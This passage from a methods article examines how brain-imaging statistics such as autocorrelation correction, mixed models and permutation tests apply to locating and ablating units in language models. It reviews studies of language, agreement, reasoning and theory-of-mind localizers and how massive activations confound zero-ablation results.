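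Brain imaging also provides evidence of how many false positives unmodelled dependence can cause. In 2012, Anders Eklund and colleagues analysed 1,482 scans of people at rest as if they had been performing a task in a block design. Any "active" voxel was a false positive, and after correction for multiple tests only about one scan in twenty should have contained one. Adolf and colleagues reproduce the results for 30-second blocks. In the analysis with the least smoothing, 18 per cent of scans contained a false positive when the scanner took an image every three seconds, 44 per cent when it took one every two seconds, and 72 per cent when it took one every second. These rates occurred even though the software included a correction for autocorrelation, which assumed that each error depends on the one before it, whereas the Galactica regressions included no correction at all.

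Long blocks make the problem worse. Olszowy, Aston and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate autocorrelation modeling substantially improves fMRI reliability*, compared three widely used analysis programs on 980 scans. In two of them, the noise left after correction produced more false positives when the assumed task alternated more slowly. Autocorrelated noise drifts slowly, so it resembles a slowly changing task. Prompts create the same problem because the on/off variable stays constant across a prompt's recorded tokens. Anything unusual about the prompt shifts all of its tokens together, and that shift can appear in the regression as an effect of the subject.

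This warning is sometimes confused with a better-known one that Eklund and colleagues published in 2016. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) explains that the 2016 warning concerned tests of the size of clusters of neighbouring voxels in group studies. Those tests relied on wrong assumptions about correlation across space, while tests of single voxels performed well. The Galactica analysis tested units one at a time and formed no spatial clusters, so it could not fail in that way.

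The Galactica study included its own version of the resting-state check, a comparison of two sets of random-topic prompts, which produced few active units. But the threshold was so strict that even a handful of active units would mean the real false positive rate was far above the nominal one.

Studying tokens rather than prompts does not make the tokens of one prompt independent. The same problem arises in biology when researchers treat pregnant rodents to learn about the offspring, since littermates are not independent even when the hypothesis is about individual offspring. *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (Lazic, Mellor and colleagues, 2020) discusses this case.

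### Separate calls or one continuous text

The way prompts enter the model affects how far dependence between tokens extends. In the Galactica experiment, the researchers ran each prompt in a fresh call and then joined the recordings end to end. The resulting time series consists of 21 short, unrelated series. With ten tokens per block, it has 209 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 20 of which straddle a join between two prompts. A program that estimates autocorrelation from the joined series would treat the last token of a prompt about tumours and the first token of a prompt about, say, gardening as consecutive moments of one process.

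A closer imitation of a scanning session would put all 21 blocks into one long text. Attention can then carry information from "off" blocks into the activations of "on" blocks, and vice versa. fMRI has carry-over too, but it follows a roughly known haemodynamic curve and fades within half a minute. Attention has no fixed curve, because the weight a token gives to an earlier block depends on the content of both. A control prompt about museums might strongly affect a later block on palaeontology and hardly affect one on pathology. The influence also doesn't have to fade with distance, as long as the earlier block is still in the model's context window. The model could also start to predict the alternation itself, since it is trained to predict what comes next.

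| | A separate call for each prompt | One continuous text |
|---|---|---|
| What a token can attend to | Its own prompt and continuation | All earlier blocks as well |
| Carry-over between blocks | None | Possible over any distance the model can process |
| Independent observations | Prompts | Whole texts |
| Position in the text | Starts again with each prompt | Rises throughout the experiment |
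| Benefit of alternating conditions | None | Cancels steady trends |

Alternating "off" and "on" blocks keeps a steady trend across a continuous text from affecting the contrast. With 11 "off" and 10 "on" blocks of equal length, the average block number is 11 in both conditions, so a steady rise in a unit's activation adds equally to both averages and cancels. A curved trend does not cancel completely. Because the sequence opens with an "off" block, any effect specific to the start of a text enters only the control average.

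The bigger drawback is that later blocks depend on earlier ones, so one continuous text is arguably a single observation, however many blocks it contains. To run a valid test, researchers would need many such texts, with different prompts in different random orders, and would calculate one on/off difference per text. That effort makes sense for studying how a model changes during a long conversation, but separate calls are better for the simpler question of whether pathology prompts activate different units from other prompts.

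### When the model writes part of the stimulus

In a standard fMRI design, the experimenter fixes the stimulus before the scan starts, so the analyst knows the columns of the design matrix in advance. When a model generates text, each new token becomes part of the next input, so the stimulus is not fixed in advance. Nine of the ten recordings in a Galactica block probably came from words the model had written itself. The nearest equivalent in a scanner would be a participant who speaks aloud and then listens to their own speech.

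Generation also raises the correlation between recordings within a prompt. Two prompts that differ by one word may lead the model to generate different first tokens, which then influence every later token. If Galactica continues one pathology prompt with a list of references and another with a definition, all the tokens of the first continuation will share the features of a reference list. The ten recordings then reflect the early difference in output more than they reflect ten separate responses to pathology.

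Differences between conditions also become harder to interpret. Suppose a unit is more active after pathology prompts. It may respond to the subject of the prompt or to medical words, which the model writes more often after such prompts. Adding a column to the regression for each token's identity would adjust for the words, but it would also remove part of the effect that the researchers want to measure, because the subject of the prompt influences which words the model writes.

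It is cleaner to record the model while it processes fixed texts, so that its own output never enters the input. If the continuations matter, researchers can feed the model the same continuation twice, once after its original prompt and once after a control prompt of the same length. The words and their positions are then identical, so any difference in activation comes from the prompt. Generated text is the right material for monitoring a model as it answers, which Nencka and colleagues propose, but the analysis then has to treat each complete answer as one outcome of the experiment.

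### Position and token identity

Some properties of a token, such as its position, change activations whatever the text is about. Lubana and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each position across many texts, which is roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe them, and found that it rose steadily as the texts went on. The correlation between tokens a given distance apart also differed between early and late positions. The series is therefore non-stationary, meaning that its statistical properties change over time. Both measures stayed almost constant in an artificial signal that the researchers constructed to be stationary.

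The first token of a text has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its attention step can only return information about the token itself, and in many models a few units take extreme values there. An analysis that includes first tokens can therefore produce results that depend heavily on one position. Recording only generated tokens avoids this problem but doesn't align positions across texts, because a generated token's position depends on the length of its prompt.

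Token identity matters most in the early layers, because the residual stream for a word such as "the" starts from the same values whether the text is about fossils or elections (apart from any position vector). The effects of token identity only add noise if both conditions contain similar mixtures of words, but can produce a contrast unrelated to the subject if the mixtures differ. For example, a unit that responds to full stops would look like a pathology unit if the model wrote shorter sentences about pathology than about other subjects.

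When the texts are fixed, researchers can match the two conditions for length and for common words, compare tokens only at the same position, or add position and word frequency as nuisance columns, much as fMRI analysts do with head movement. A nuisance column removes only the form of influence it describes, so a straight line for position will miss an effect confined to the first two tokens.

### What a p-value means without measurement noise

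A model with fixed weights and deterministic decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, gives the same activations every time it runs on the same prompt. If the claim were only that a unit is more active for these ten pathology prompts than for these eleven others, researchers could compare the averages without a significance test.

A p-value is meaningful when the prompts represent a larger population. It then describes how surprising the observed difference would be if both sets of prompts came from populations with the same average activation. The variation in the denominator of the t statistic comes from the choice of prompts. Sampling tokens during generation would add a second source of variation, but repeated answers to one prompt correspond to what Lazic calls technical replicates, like two measurements on a single blood sample. They make the estimate for that prompt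 more precise but add no information about other prompts.

The psychologist Herbert Clark warned language researchers about this problem in 1973, but brain imaging largely ignored it for decades. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) illustrate it in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*. A brain region may respond more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", but this does not show that it responds more to nouns than to verbs, because six other words might give a different result. Of the 100 fMRI experiments they reviewed, 63 used several stimuli that the researchers clearly wanted to generalise beyond. Westfall and colleagues knew of no fMRI study with a substantive aim that had modelled both participants and stimuli as samples from larger populations.

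One of their re-analyses used data from 111 people who looked at 20 angry or fearful faces and three geometric shapes. The usual analysis, which treats people as a sample but stimuli as fixed, gave a standardised effect of 26 for faces against shapes in the amygdala, a region associated with emotion. When they also let each stimulus have its own effect, the figure fell to 2.8. The difference between angry and fearful faces fell from 3.3 to 0.7, which is indistinguishable from chance. The estimated average responses hardly changed, but their uncertainty became much larger.

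In their simulations, this inflation grew with the number of participants and shrank with the number of stimuli. Real data followed the same pattern. Allowing for differences between stimuli reduced the average effect by 4 per cent in a task that drew on more than 7,000 arithmetic problems, and by 45 per cent in a story task that presented the same six stimuli to nearly everyone.

A typical language model study has one "participant", the model, and tokens take the role that participants have in neuroimaging studies. Thousands of tokens from a few prompts make a contrast look extremely precise without showing that it would hold for new prompts. With only one model, the conclusion also applies only to that model, which is fine if the researchers claim no more. Conclusions about prompts are limited in the same way. Prompts that ChatGPT wrote in response to one instruction are, at best, a sample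 of what it would write for that instruction.

The Galactica study's five runs protect it against false positives better than its threshold does, because each run used new prompts. Suppose pseudoreplication made one per cent of the units, about 2,600, falsely active in each run. If the errors in different runs were independent, the chance of a given unit being falsely active in at least three of four runs would be 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴, or about four in a million, so only about one unit would enter a template by mistake. In practice some units are more prone to false positives than others, so the number would be higher. Even so, pseudoreplication casts much more doubt on the number of active units in a single run than on the overlap between runs.

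### Testing at the level of prompts

The simplest remedy is to reduce each prompt to one number per unit, such as the average over its tokens, and compare the 10 "on" averages with the 11 "off" averages. This assumes that the prompts are independent and that an average captures the relevant response. The average may hide a unit that responds strongly at only one token. In the invented example with r = 0.3, the test gives 3.4, the same as the design-effect correction, because the variance of a prompt's average already includes the correlation between its tokens.

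With averages, however, there are only 19 degrees of freedom, so a p-value of 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ requires a t statistic of nearly 12. The means of the two conditions would have to differ by about five standard deviations of the prompt averages. The calculation also assumes that the averages follow a normal distribution far into its tail, which 21 observations are too few to check.

Another approach keeps all the tokens and models their dependence. The simplest autocorrelation model assumes that each error is a fixed fraction ρ of the previous one plus new noise. The correlation between two tokens is then ρ if they are one step apart, ρ² if they are two steps apart, and so on. This suits a process in which the influence of the past gradually fades, but it suits prompts less well because their subject and style affect the tenth token as much as the first. Suppose neighbouring tokens correlate at 0.3.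 If the correlation fades as the model assumes, the design effect for ten tokens is about 1.7. If all pairs of tokens in the prompt correlate at 0.3, it is 3.7. An analyst who wrongly assumes fading would reduce the statistic of 6.6 only to 5.0 instead of 3.4. The model also has to restart at every new prompt, and it assumes stationarity, which the measurements of Lubana and colleagues contradict.

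Lubana and colleagues handle dependence differently in Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part, and assumes only that the new part is uncorrelated over time. They designed the method to find interpretable features, and it would be a poor way to prepare data for a block contrast. The predictable part contains the slowly changing information about context, so an analyst who kept only the new part would probably discard much of the signal for the subject.

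Mixed models describe the structure of the experiment directly. For token j of prompt i, with xᵢ equal to 1 for an "on" prompt and 0 for an "off" prompt:

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢⱼ

The term uᵢ is a random effect, a shift shared by all tokens of prompt i. The model treats these shifts as draws from a normal distribution and estimates their variance, so the uncertainty of β₁ covers new prompts. When all prompts have the same number of tokens, the model gives the same result as an analysis of prompt averages. Mixed models are more useful when the lengths differ, or when the researcher wants random effects for words that recur in many prompts. Like the formula for the design effect, this version assumes that any two tokens of a prompt correlate equally. Computing time is a practical obstacle. It led Westfall and colleagues to fit their model to 100 brain regions instead of individual voxels,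 and Galactica has more than a quarter of a million recorded outputs.

Permutation tests need fewer assumptions about distributions. The analyst shuffles the "on" and "off" labels many times, recalculates the statistic each time, and counts how often a shuffled statistic is at least as large as the real one. The labels must be exchangeable. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) defines this to mean that if the experimental condition has no effect, shuffling leaves the joint distribution of the errors unchanged. Whole prompts can meet this requirement, but individual tokens do not, because tokens within a prompt depend on one another.

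Adolf and colleagues measured how shuffling at the wrong level affects false positives. They simulated 500 voxels over 420 images with no real effect and a correlation of 0.4 between successive images. Shuffling single images produced at least one false positive in 81 per cent of the simulated experiments, against a target of 5 per cent. Shuffling blocks of 20 images reduced this to 5.4 per cent. In a language model, each prompt can be treated as a block, provided that it was run in a separate call. In a continuous text, reordering the blocks would have changed the activations themselves, and shuffling the labels afterwards cannot reproduce that change.

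With 21 prompts, the number of ways to choose the ten "on" labels is

21! / (10! × 11!) = 352,716

The real labelling is one of 352,716 possible labellings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/352,716, or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. This is about 7,000 times larger than the Bonferroni threshold of 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, so no unit could pass, however strongly it responded. The experiment would need at least 35 prompts to reach that threshold, and the analyst would then have to work through more than four billion labellings.

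The analyst can replace the tiny per-unit threshold with a single threshold based on the largest statistic in the model. For every shuffled labelling, the analyst calculates the t statistic of all 259,744 units and keeps only the largest absolute value. These maxima show how large the strongest result in the model tends to be when the labels are meaningless. A unit's corrected p-value is the share of labellings, including the real one, whose maximum is at least as large as the absolute value of that unit's statistic. This controls the family-wise error rate because, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, a set of tests contains a false positive exactly when its largest statistic exceeds the threshold.

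A corrected p-value of 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ is now easily small enough. The analyst doesn't need all 352,716 labellings, because 9,999 random ones plus the real one allow a p-value as small as 0.0001, the family-wise level that Nencka and colleagues probably used. The model doesn't have to run again, since shuffling only changes which rows of a stored table of 21 prompt averages count as "on". Each shuffled labelling applies to all units, which preserves the correlations between them. Counting an output twice doesn't affect the correction, because a duplicate never changes the maximum.

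Winkler and colleagues recommend a statistic such as t rather than the raw difference in means, because units with large activations would otherwise supply the maximum nearly every time. If prompt length affects the activations, prompts of different lengths are not exchangeable. For such cases, Winkler and colleagues describe a procedure in which the analyst fits a model with length alone, shuffles the residuals, adds the fitted effect of length back and repeats the full analysis on the result.

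*Statistical inferences under the Null hypothesis* points out that even a valid permutation test does not show how the conditions differ. A significant result means that the labels are not exchangeable, which could be because the averages differ or because the spreads do. Prompts on a single subject are probably more alike than prompts on random topics, so their activations may vary less. The Galactica experiment used nearly equal numbers of prompts in the two conditions, which makes the t statistic less sensitive to such a difference in spread.

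## Locating language units with a brain-imaging contrast

Recording one value per unit for each text removes the problem of dependent tokens, because every observation comes from a different text. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) did this in *The LLM Language Network*, when they applied the language localizer from brain imaging to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve nonwords, the same material neuroscientists use to find the language network in people.

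The units were the outputs of each transformer layer, in other words the residual stream after that layer. A model such as LLaMA-3-8B, with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, has 131,072 of them. For each text, the researchers kept only the activations at the final token, which can draw on all the earlier tokens through attention. They then compared the size of each unit's activations in the two conditions using Welch's t test:

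t = (m_S − m_N) / √(s_S²/240 + s_N²/240)

Here m_S and m_N are the unit's mean activation magnitudes for sentences and nonwords, and s_S² and s_N² are the variances. Welch's test allows the variances to differ, but with equal numbers of texts it gives the same t as the ordinary two-sample test, which is also what the Galactica regression reduces to. Only the degrees of freedom differ, and these don't matter here because the researchers used t only to rank the units. They called the 1 per cent of units with the highest t values the model's language network, which contains 1,310 units in LLaMA-3-8B.

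Models split unfamiliar strings into many short tokens, so twelve nonwords produce far more tokens than twelve ordinary words. To keep the lengths similar, AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every text off after 12 tokens. This keeps nearly all of a sentence but probably only about half of a nonword string, which often ends in the middle of a nonword. Some units may therefore have a high t value because they distinguish complete common words from fragments, which has little to do with understanding sentences.

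### Where the units lie

The language units cluster in certain layers, and their distribution looks much the same before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The researchers also calculated a selectivity index for each layer. They added up 1 − p over all units whose responses to sentences and nonwords differed significantly, then divided by the number of units in the layer. Each significant unit contributes between 0.95 and 1, so the index is close to the share of the layer's units that are significant.

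A unit recorded after layer 20 includes everything the first 20 layers have added to that coordinate of the residual stream, so a high index doesn't mean that the layer itself does the language processing. If layer 12 adds a strong difference between sentences and nonwords to a coordinate, the same coordinate can also qualify as a language unit in layers 13, 14 and 15. The 1,310 units of a language network may therefore represent many fewer distinct coordinates.

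A unit's position within a layer has no meaning. Renumbering the coordinates of the residual stream and rearranging the weights to match would not change the model's outputs. An ordinary transformer therefore has no counterpart to a language region in the brain, where responsive voxels lie next to each other.

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a small model that does have a spatial layout. They placed the 784 outputs of each attention and MLP step on a 28 × 28 grid and added a penalty to the usual training objective:

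spatial loss = ½ × (1 − corr(r, d))

The vector r lists the correlation between each pair of units' activations, and d lists the inverse of the distance between them. The penalty is small when the activations of neighbouring units are strongly correlated. With 160 sentences and 160 nonword strings, the language localizer then found several clusters of responsive units, much as it does in the brain.

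The result supports the idea that a training penalty that pushes neighbouring units to behave alike can produce brain-like maps, but it isn't evidence of regions in models trained without the penalty. Rathi and colleagues also averaged neighbouring units before testing them, to imitate voxels, and this creates some clustering by itself. Moran's I measures how similar neighbours are, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a comparison model trained without the penalty, averaging raised it from 0.11 to 0.60 for a contrast between verbs and nouns.

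### What the units respond to

Because choosing the top 1 per cent always returns some units, AlKhamissi and colleagues measured the responses of the selected units to new material in ten of the models. They used four conditions from studies of the human language network:

- sentences;
- unconnected words, which have word meanings but no sentence structure;
- "Jabberwocky" sentences, in which nonwords replace the content words, so that structure remains without most of the meaning;
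- unconnected nonwords, which have neither.

In the brain, the language network responds most to sentences, less to unconnected words and Jabberwocky, and least to unconnected nonwords. The models' language units showed a similar pattern on average, while randomly chosen units did not. The language units also responded more to natural language than to arithmetic equations, C++ code or random characters with the same number of tokens. This makes it unlikely that the localizer just picked up quirks of its 480 texts.

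The similarity to the brain may not hold for every model. In both TopoLM and its comparison model, sentences produced no stronger response than unconnected words. Rathi and colleagues suspect that this is a general shortcoming of transformers, but their models were about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and most of the models in the other study were far larger.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested whether the language units predict fMRI recordings better than random units. They fitted a ridge regression from the units to the response of the human language network and measured the correlation between predicted and actual responses on held-out sentences. They used two data sets, one from five people who read 1,000 short sentences and one from 15 people who read passages on various topics. For the passages, they put all sentences from each passage into either the training set or the test set,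 which avoids the flaw that Feghhi and colleagues found in earlier work.

The language units had a clear advantage over random units only when the regression used very few units. In permutation tests on the passage data, they did better at 0.03 and 0.06 per cent of the model's units (p = 0.001 and 0.004) but not at any larger share. With the single sentences, the advantage lasted up to 0.25 per cent. At 1 per cent, the size that defines the language network, there was no significant difference in either data set. This is probably because information about a sentence is spread across the residual stream, so a regression can recover it from almost any large set of units.

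### Disabling the units

The researchers also ablated, or disabled, between 0.125 and 1 per cent of units in the same ten models, starting with those with the highest t values. They compared the effect with that of disabling equally many units chosen at random from the rest, averaged over three draws.

Three benchmarks measured the damage. SyntaxGym consists of 30 grammar tests. BLiMP contains 67,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one acceptable and one not, and a model is right if it gives the acceptable one a higher probability. GLUE covers broader tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The following percentages are averages of the ten models' published scores.

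| Benchmark | Intact model | 0.125% language units disabled | 0.125% random units disabled | 1% language units disabled | 1% random units disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxGym | 80.8 | 62.8 | 80.4 | 34.4 | 78.0 |
| BLiMP | 82.7 | 71.7 | 82.5 | 58.7 | 80.8 |
| GLUE | 56.5 | 48.5 | 56.2 | 41.3 | 54.0 |

Models differ widely in how many language units must be disabled to substantially lower their benchmark scores. Disabling 46 language units in Gemma-2B lowered its average over the three benchmarks from 69.7 to 45.4 per cent. In LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, disabling 163 units lowered the average only from 77.1 to 75.4 per cent.

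AlKhamissi and colleagues report a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰ for the smallest ablation, with an effect of 0.8 standard deviations. Reaching such a p-value with an effect of that size takes more than a hundred observations, so the test must have treated many results from the same ten models as independent. The direction of the effect is still hard to doubt, because disabling 1 per cent of units reduced performance more in all ten models when those were language units than when they were random ones.

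It is less clear what the models lost. Several fell close to 50 per cent on BLiMP, the score expected from guessing. A model that had lost its grammar would score about that, but so would one that had stopped working altogether. When the researchers asked the ablated Mistral-7B to continue "The quick brown fox", it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". It continued the sentence correctly when they disabled random units instead.

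Studies of people with brain damage can show that the damage impaired only language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not show this in a language model, because the model receives every task as text and fails at all of them if it cannot process text. Their localizers for reasoning and theory of mind gave less consistent results than their language localizer.

### Do different kinds of agreement share units?

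A narrower contrast allows more specific questions, and ablating the units it selects does less damage to the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences to test whether a model uses the same units for different rules of grammar. Tuckute is an author of both this study and the language-network study, and the method is nearly identical. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the final token, took absolute values, calculated Welch's t, and kept the top 1 per cent of units. They did this separately for each of the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, with 1,000 sentence pairs per phenomenon, in seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

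The selected units were stable across different sentence pairs. When the researchers split each phenomenon's pairs in half and selected units from each half, the two sets shared between 63 and 95 per cent of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1 per cent for two random sets. As a control, the researchers took only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical". The overlap was then 1.03 per cent, so the method does not consistently select the same units when there is no real difference to find.

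To test whether the units matter for grammar, the researchers selected them on half of the pairs and measured accuracy on the other half. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units. Much of the average drop came from Gemma, which lost 20.9 points, and Mistral, which lost 12.7. The other five models lost 3.9 points on average, and one of them, DeepSeek, lost only 0.8. When the researchers disabled 5 per cent of units instead of 1, accuracy fell by 15.2 points for selected units and 12.7 for random ones, which narrowed the gap from 5.9 points to 2.5.

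Agreement means that words must match in features such as number or gender. BLiMP tests it between determiners and nouns ("these keys"), between subjects and verbs ("the keys are"), and between anaphors such as "herself" and the words they refer to. The table gives the average percentage of selected units that two phenomena share.

| Kind of agreement | Shared with phenomena of the same kind | Shared with other kinds of agreement | Shared with other grammatical phenomena |
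|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun | 68.9 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Subject–verb | 40.3 | 23.2 | 6.8 |
| Anaphor | 23.1 | 15.3 | 5.7 |

Most other categories of grammar showed no such pattern. Phenomena involving quantifiers shared slightly fewer units with one another (2.1 per cent) than with phenomena from other categories (3.0 per cent). No unit in any model was selected for all 67 phenomena, which counts against a general "syntax network". Agreement, however, seems to rely on partly shared units. The largest overlap, 86 per cent, was between two determiner–noun tests, one of which makes the sentence ungrammatical by changing the noun and the other by changing the determiner. The overlap would be smaller if the units responded only to the form of the changed word.

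It is less certain that the shared units respond specifically to grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues built another set of pairs by replacing a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which changes the meaning but leaves the grammar intact. The units selected with these pairs overlapped by 13.3 per cent with the agreement units. They note that this is somewhat lower than the overlap between different kinds of agreement. But it is well above the 6 to 8 per cent overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena, so some of the agreement units may respond to any unexpected word.

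The researchers also repeated the analysis in Russian and Chinese, using Gemma. In Russian, different kinds of agreement shared 22 to 26 per cent of their units with one another, while agreement and other phenomena shared 16 to 19 per cent. The Chinese results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The three categories of agreement in Chinese shared only 0.5 to 2.5 per cent of their units with one another, and chance would give 1 per cent.

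Russian agreement shared about 10 per cent of its units with English agreement, and Chinese agreement shared about 2 per cent. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar tended to share more units for subject–verb agreement (a rank correlation of 0.46). Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared the most, at 72 per cent. But closely related languages also have similar words, and the analysis did not separate the effects of vocabulary and grammar.

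### Extreme values and zero ablation

Models that collapse after losing a few dozen units may do so for a simpler reason than damage to a language network. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, note that a few units have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Storing these values less precisely can be enough to ruin a model. Hanna and colleagues argue that a contrast of activation magnitudes tends to pick such units, and that setting them to zero (zero ablation) gives later layers inputs unlike those in training. The model would then fail whether or not the units had anything to do with language. They prefer to look for circuits, using methods that avoid zero ablation.

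*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) shows that zeroing a few extremely large values in the residual stream can severely damage a model. In LLaMA-2-7B, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, became infinite when these values were set to zero in the one layer where they first appear. Zeroing the same number of average-sized activations did no harm. Replacing each extreme value with its own mean also changed almost nothing, so the model seems to depend on these values as constants, regardless of the input text.

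*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that zeroing massive activations is very harmful in LLaMA-2-7B, moderately harmful in Falcon-7B and apparently harmless in Falcon-2-11B. But Falcon-7B's SyntaxGym score fell from 80 to 26 per cent when AlKhamissi and colleagues disabled 1 per cent of its units, so massive activations may not fully explain the damage.

It is harder to say whether the localizer favours extreme units. Large activations do not by themselves produce a large t, because multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 multiplies both the difference between the means and the standard error by 20, so t stays the same.

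Taking absolute values changes this, because it favours units whose activations lie far from zero. Suppose two units each have a standard deviation of 1 and an average activation 0.5 higher for sentences than for nonwords, with 240 texts per condition. The first unit's activations vary around 10 for nonwords and 10.5 for sentences. They are practically always positive, so taking absolute values has no effect, and t is about 5.5. The second unit's activations vary around 0 for nonwords and 0.5 for sentences. Taking absolute values makes the negative ones positive, which removes most of the difference and lowers t to about 1.7. Both units distinguish sentences from nonwords equally well, but the localizer would rank the first much higher. Zero ablation would also push the first unit further from its normal range.

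*House of Cards* (2024) found massive activations at the start of the text in some models and at the first punctuation mark in others, whereas the localizer reads the final token. The localizer may therefore miss a massive activation but still select the coordinate that contains it, because of an ordinary difference at the final token. If the ablation then zeroes that coordinate at every token, it removes the massive activation too. The ablation would not have to be in the layer where the activation arises, since *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge in one layer and that the affected token then changes little in later layers.

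### What a better control would show

Random units are a weak control for this problem because units with extreme values are rare. Suppose ten of the 131,072 units in LLaMA-3-8B are critical for reasons unrelated to language. A random sample of 0.125 per cent misses all ten about 99 times out of 100, and a sample of 1 per cent misses them about 90 times. Removing three random samples will therefore usually seem harmless, however much damage removing the critical units would do.

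One published result looks like an exception of this kind. Disabling 0.5 per cent of Gemma-2B's units at random left its SyntaxGym score at 79.5, but disabling 1 per cent lowered it to 65.9. If one of the three random draws included a few critical units, its score alone could have lowered the average this much. AlKhamissi and colleagues report only the averages, so this is a guess.

The study of agreement includes two checks that bear on the objection. In one, Kryvosheieva and colleagues randomly labeled grammatical sentences, partly to rule out that units were selected just for having unusually large or variable activations. The test shows that large activations alone do not get a unit selected. However, the randomly labeled groups do not differ systematically, so the test cannot show whether selection favors units with activations far from zero when the conditions do differ.

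They also repeated the ablation with units set to a mean value instead of zero, and accuracy fell by 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones. But they used a single mean over all units and layers, which was within about 0.0001 of zero in most of the models. A unit that normally has a value of 50 is just as far out of range at 0.0001 as at 0, so for those models the check effectively repeated the original experiment.

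A magnitude-matched control would be more informative. Researchers would pair each language unit with a unit from the same layer that has a similar average size and spread, at both the first and last tokens, but does not distinguish sentences from nonwords. If disabling the matched units did equal damage, researchers could conclude little about language from the collapse. If it did no damage, the objection would be much weaker. The most extreme units may have no match, and researchers could leave these out of both groups. Alternatively, they could replace each language unit's value with its own average, which preserves the constant values that the model needs.

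*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) came close to such a control. The researchers took neurons that respond to one particular language and replaced their typical values for that language with other values, a shift of about two standard deviations. They then shifted equally many randomly chosen neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This had only about 1 per cent as much effect on the model's predictions, so the choice of neurons can matter far more than the size of the shift. But because the shifts were matched in standard deviations, a neuron whose values varied unusually widely still moved further in absolute terms than its counterpart.

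Comparing the damage across two languages is another way to detect a general breakdown, because a broken model should fail in both. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that disabling Chinese-selective units hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models tested. In 12 of those models, disabling English-selective units did not hurt English significantly more than Chinese. The researchers chose these units by their estimated effect on the model's predictions, because a unit can be highly active for a language without being important for processing it.

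## The same contrasts for reasoning and for thinking about other minds

AlKhamissi and colleagues got consistent results with the language localizer in all ten models in which they disabled units. They also tried the multiple demand and theory of mind localizers on ten instruction-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters, but they report that disabling units specifically damaged mathematics in only three models and reasoning about beliefs in only four.

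For the multiple demand localizer, the researchers gave each model 100 easy addition and subtraction problems with numbers between 1 and 20, and 100 hard ones with numbers between 100 and 200. For the theory of mind localizer, they used the ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph control stories that neuroscientists use. In one false-belief story, a family leaves a tied game because of rain and misses the final score. In one control story, books from the early 1900s describe a prosperous country that a plague has since ruined. The researchers averaged each unit's activation over all tokens of a prompt, instead of using the final token as they had for language, and set the top 1 per cent of units to zero.

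AlKhamissi and colleagues measured mathematical ability on a multiple-choice version of MATH, which has 4,914 problems and a guessing score of 25 per cent. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy fell from 37.5 to 34.3 per cent without the selected units and to 35.7 per cent without random ones. If the selected units worked like the brain's multiple demand network, accuracy should have fallen more on harder problems. The researchers see this pattern in LLaMA-2-13B, Gemma-1.1-7B and Phi-3.5-Mini, but their published scores show it clearly only in LLaMA-2-13B, which scored just 29 per cent when intact. Phi lost 14.0 points on the easiest problems and 4.6 on the hardest, and Gemma lost 4.4 and 3.3.

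The test for theory of mind was ToMi, a set of short stories in which someone moves an object. In the 231 false-belief questions, a character was away when the object was moved, so the character should still expect it to be in the old place. The table gives the percentage of these questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Intact | Theory of mind units disabled | Random units disabled |
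|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 81.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 63.6 | 49.4 | 59.9 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 78.8 | 62.8 | 72.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 23.8 | 20.8 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 10.0 | 9.5 | 16.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 50.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.8 | 93.5 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 |

The models with a specific effect appear to be those in the first four rows. The effect persisted when the researchers disabled 2 per cent of units, and the gap between selected and random units grew to 26 points in Mistral and stayed between 10 and 12 points in the other three. In Qwen2.5-3B, however, disabling random units did far more damage than disabling the selected ones.

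Three of the models could hardly do the task even without ablation, so they had little ability for ablation to remove. LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B mostly answered with the object's real location, whatever the character believed, and Falcon performed close to chance.

The paper's significance tests also look too favourable, because it seems to group the models by outcome and test each group separately. Even if the localizer were useless, disabling the selected units would do more damage than disabling random ones in about half the models by chance, so testing only those models exaggerates the evidence.

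### A larger test with a misleading control

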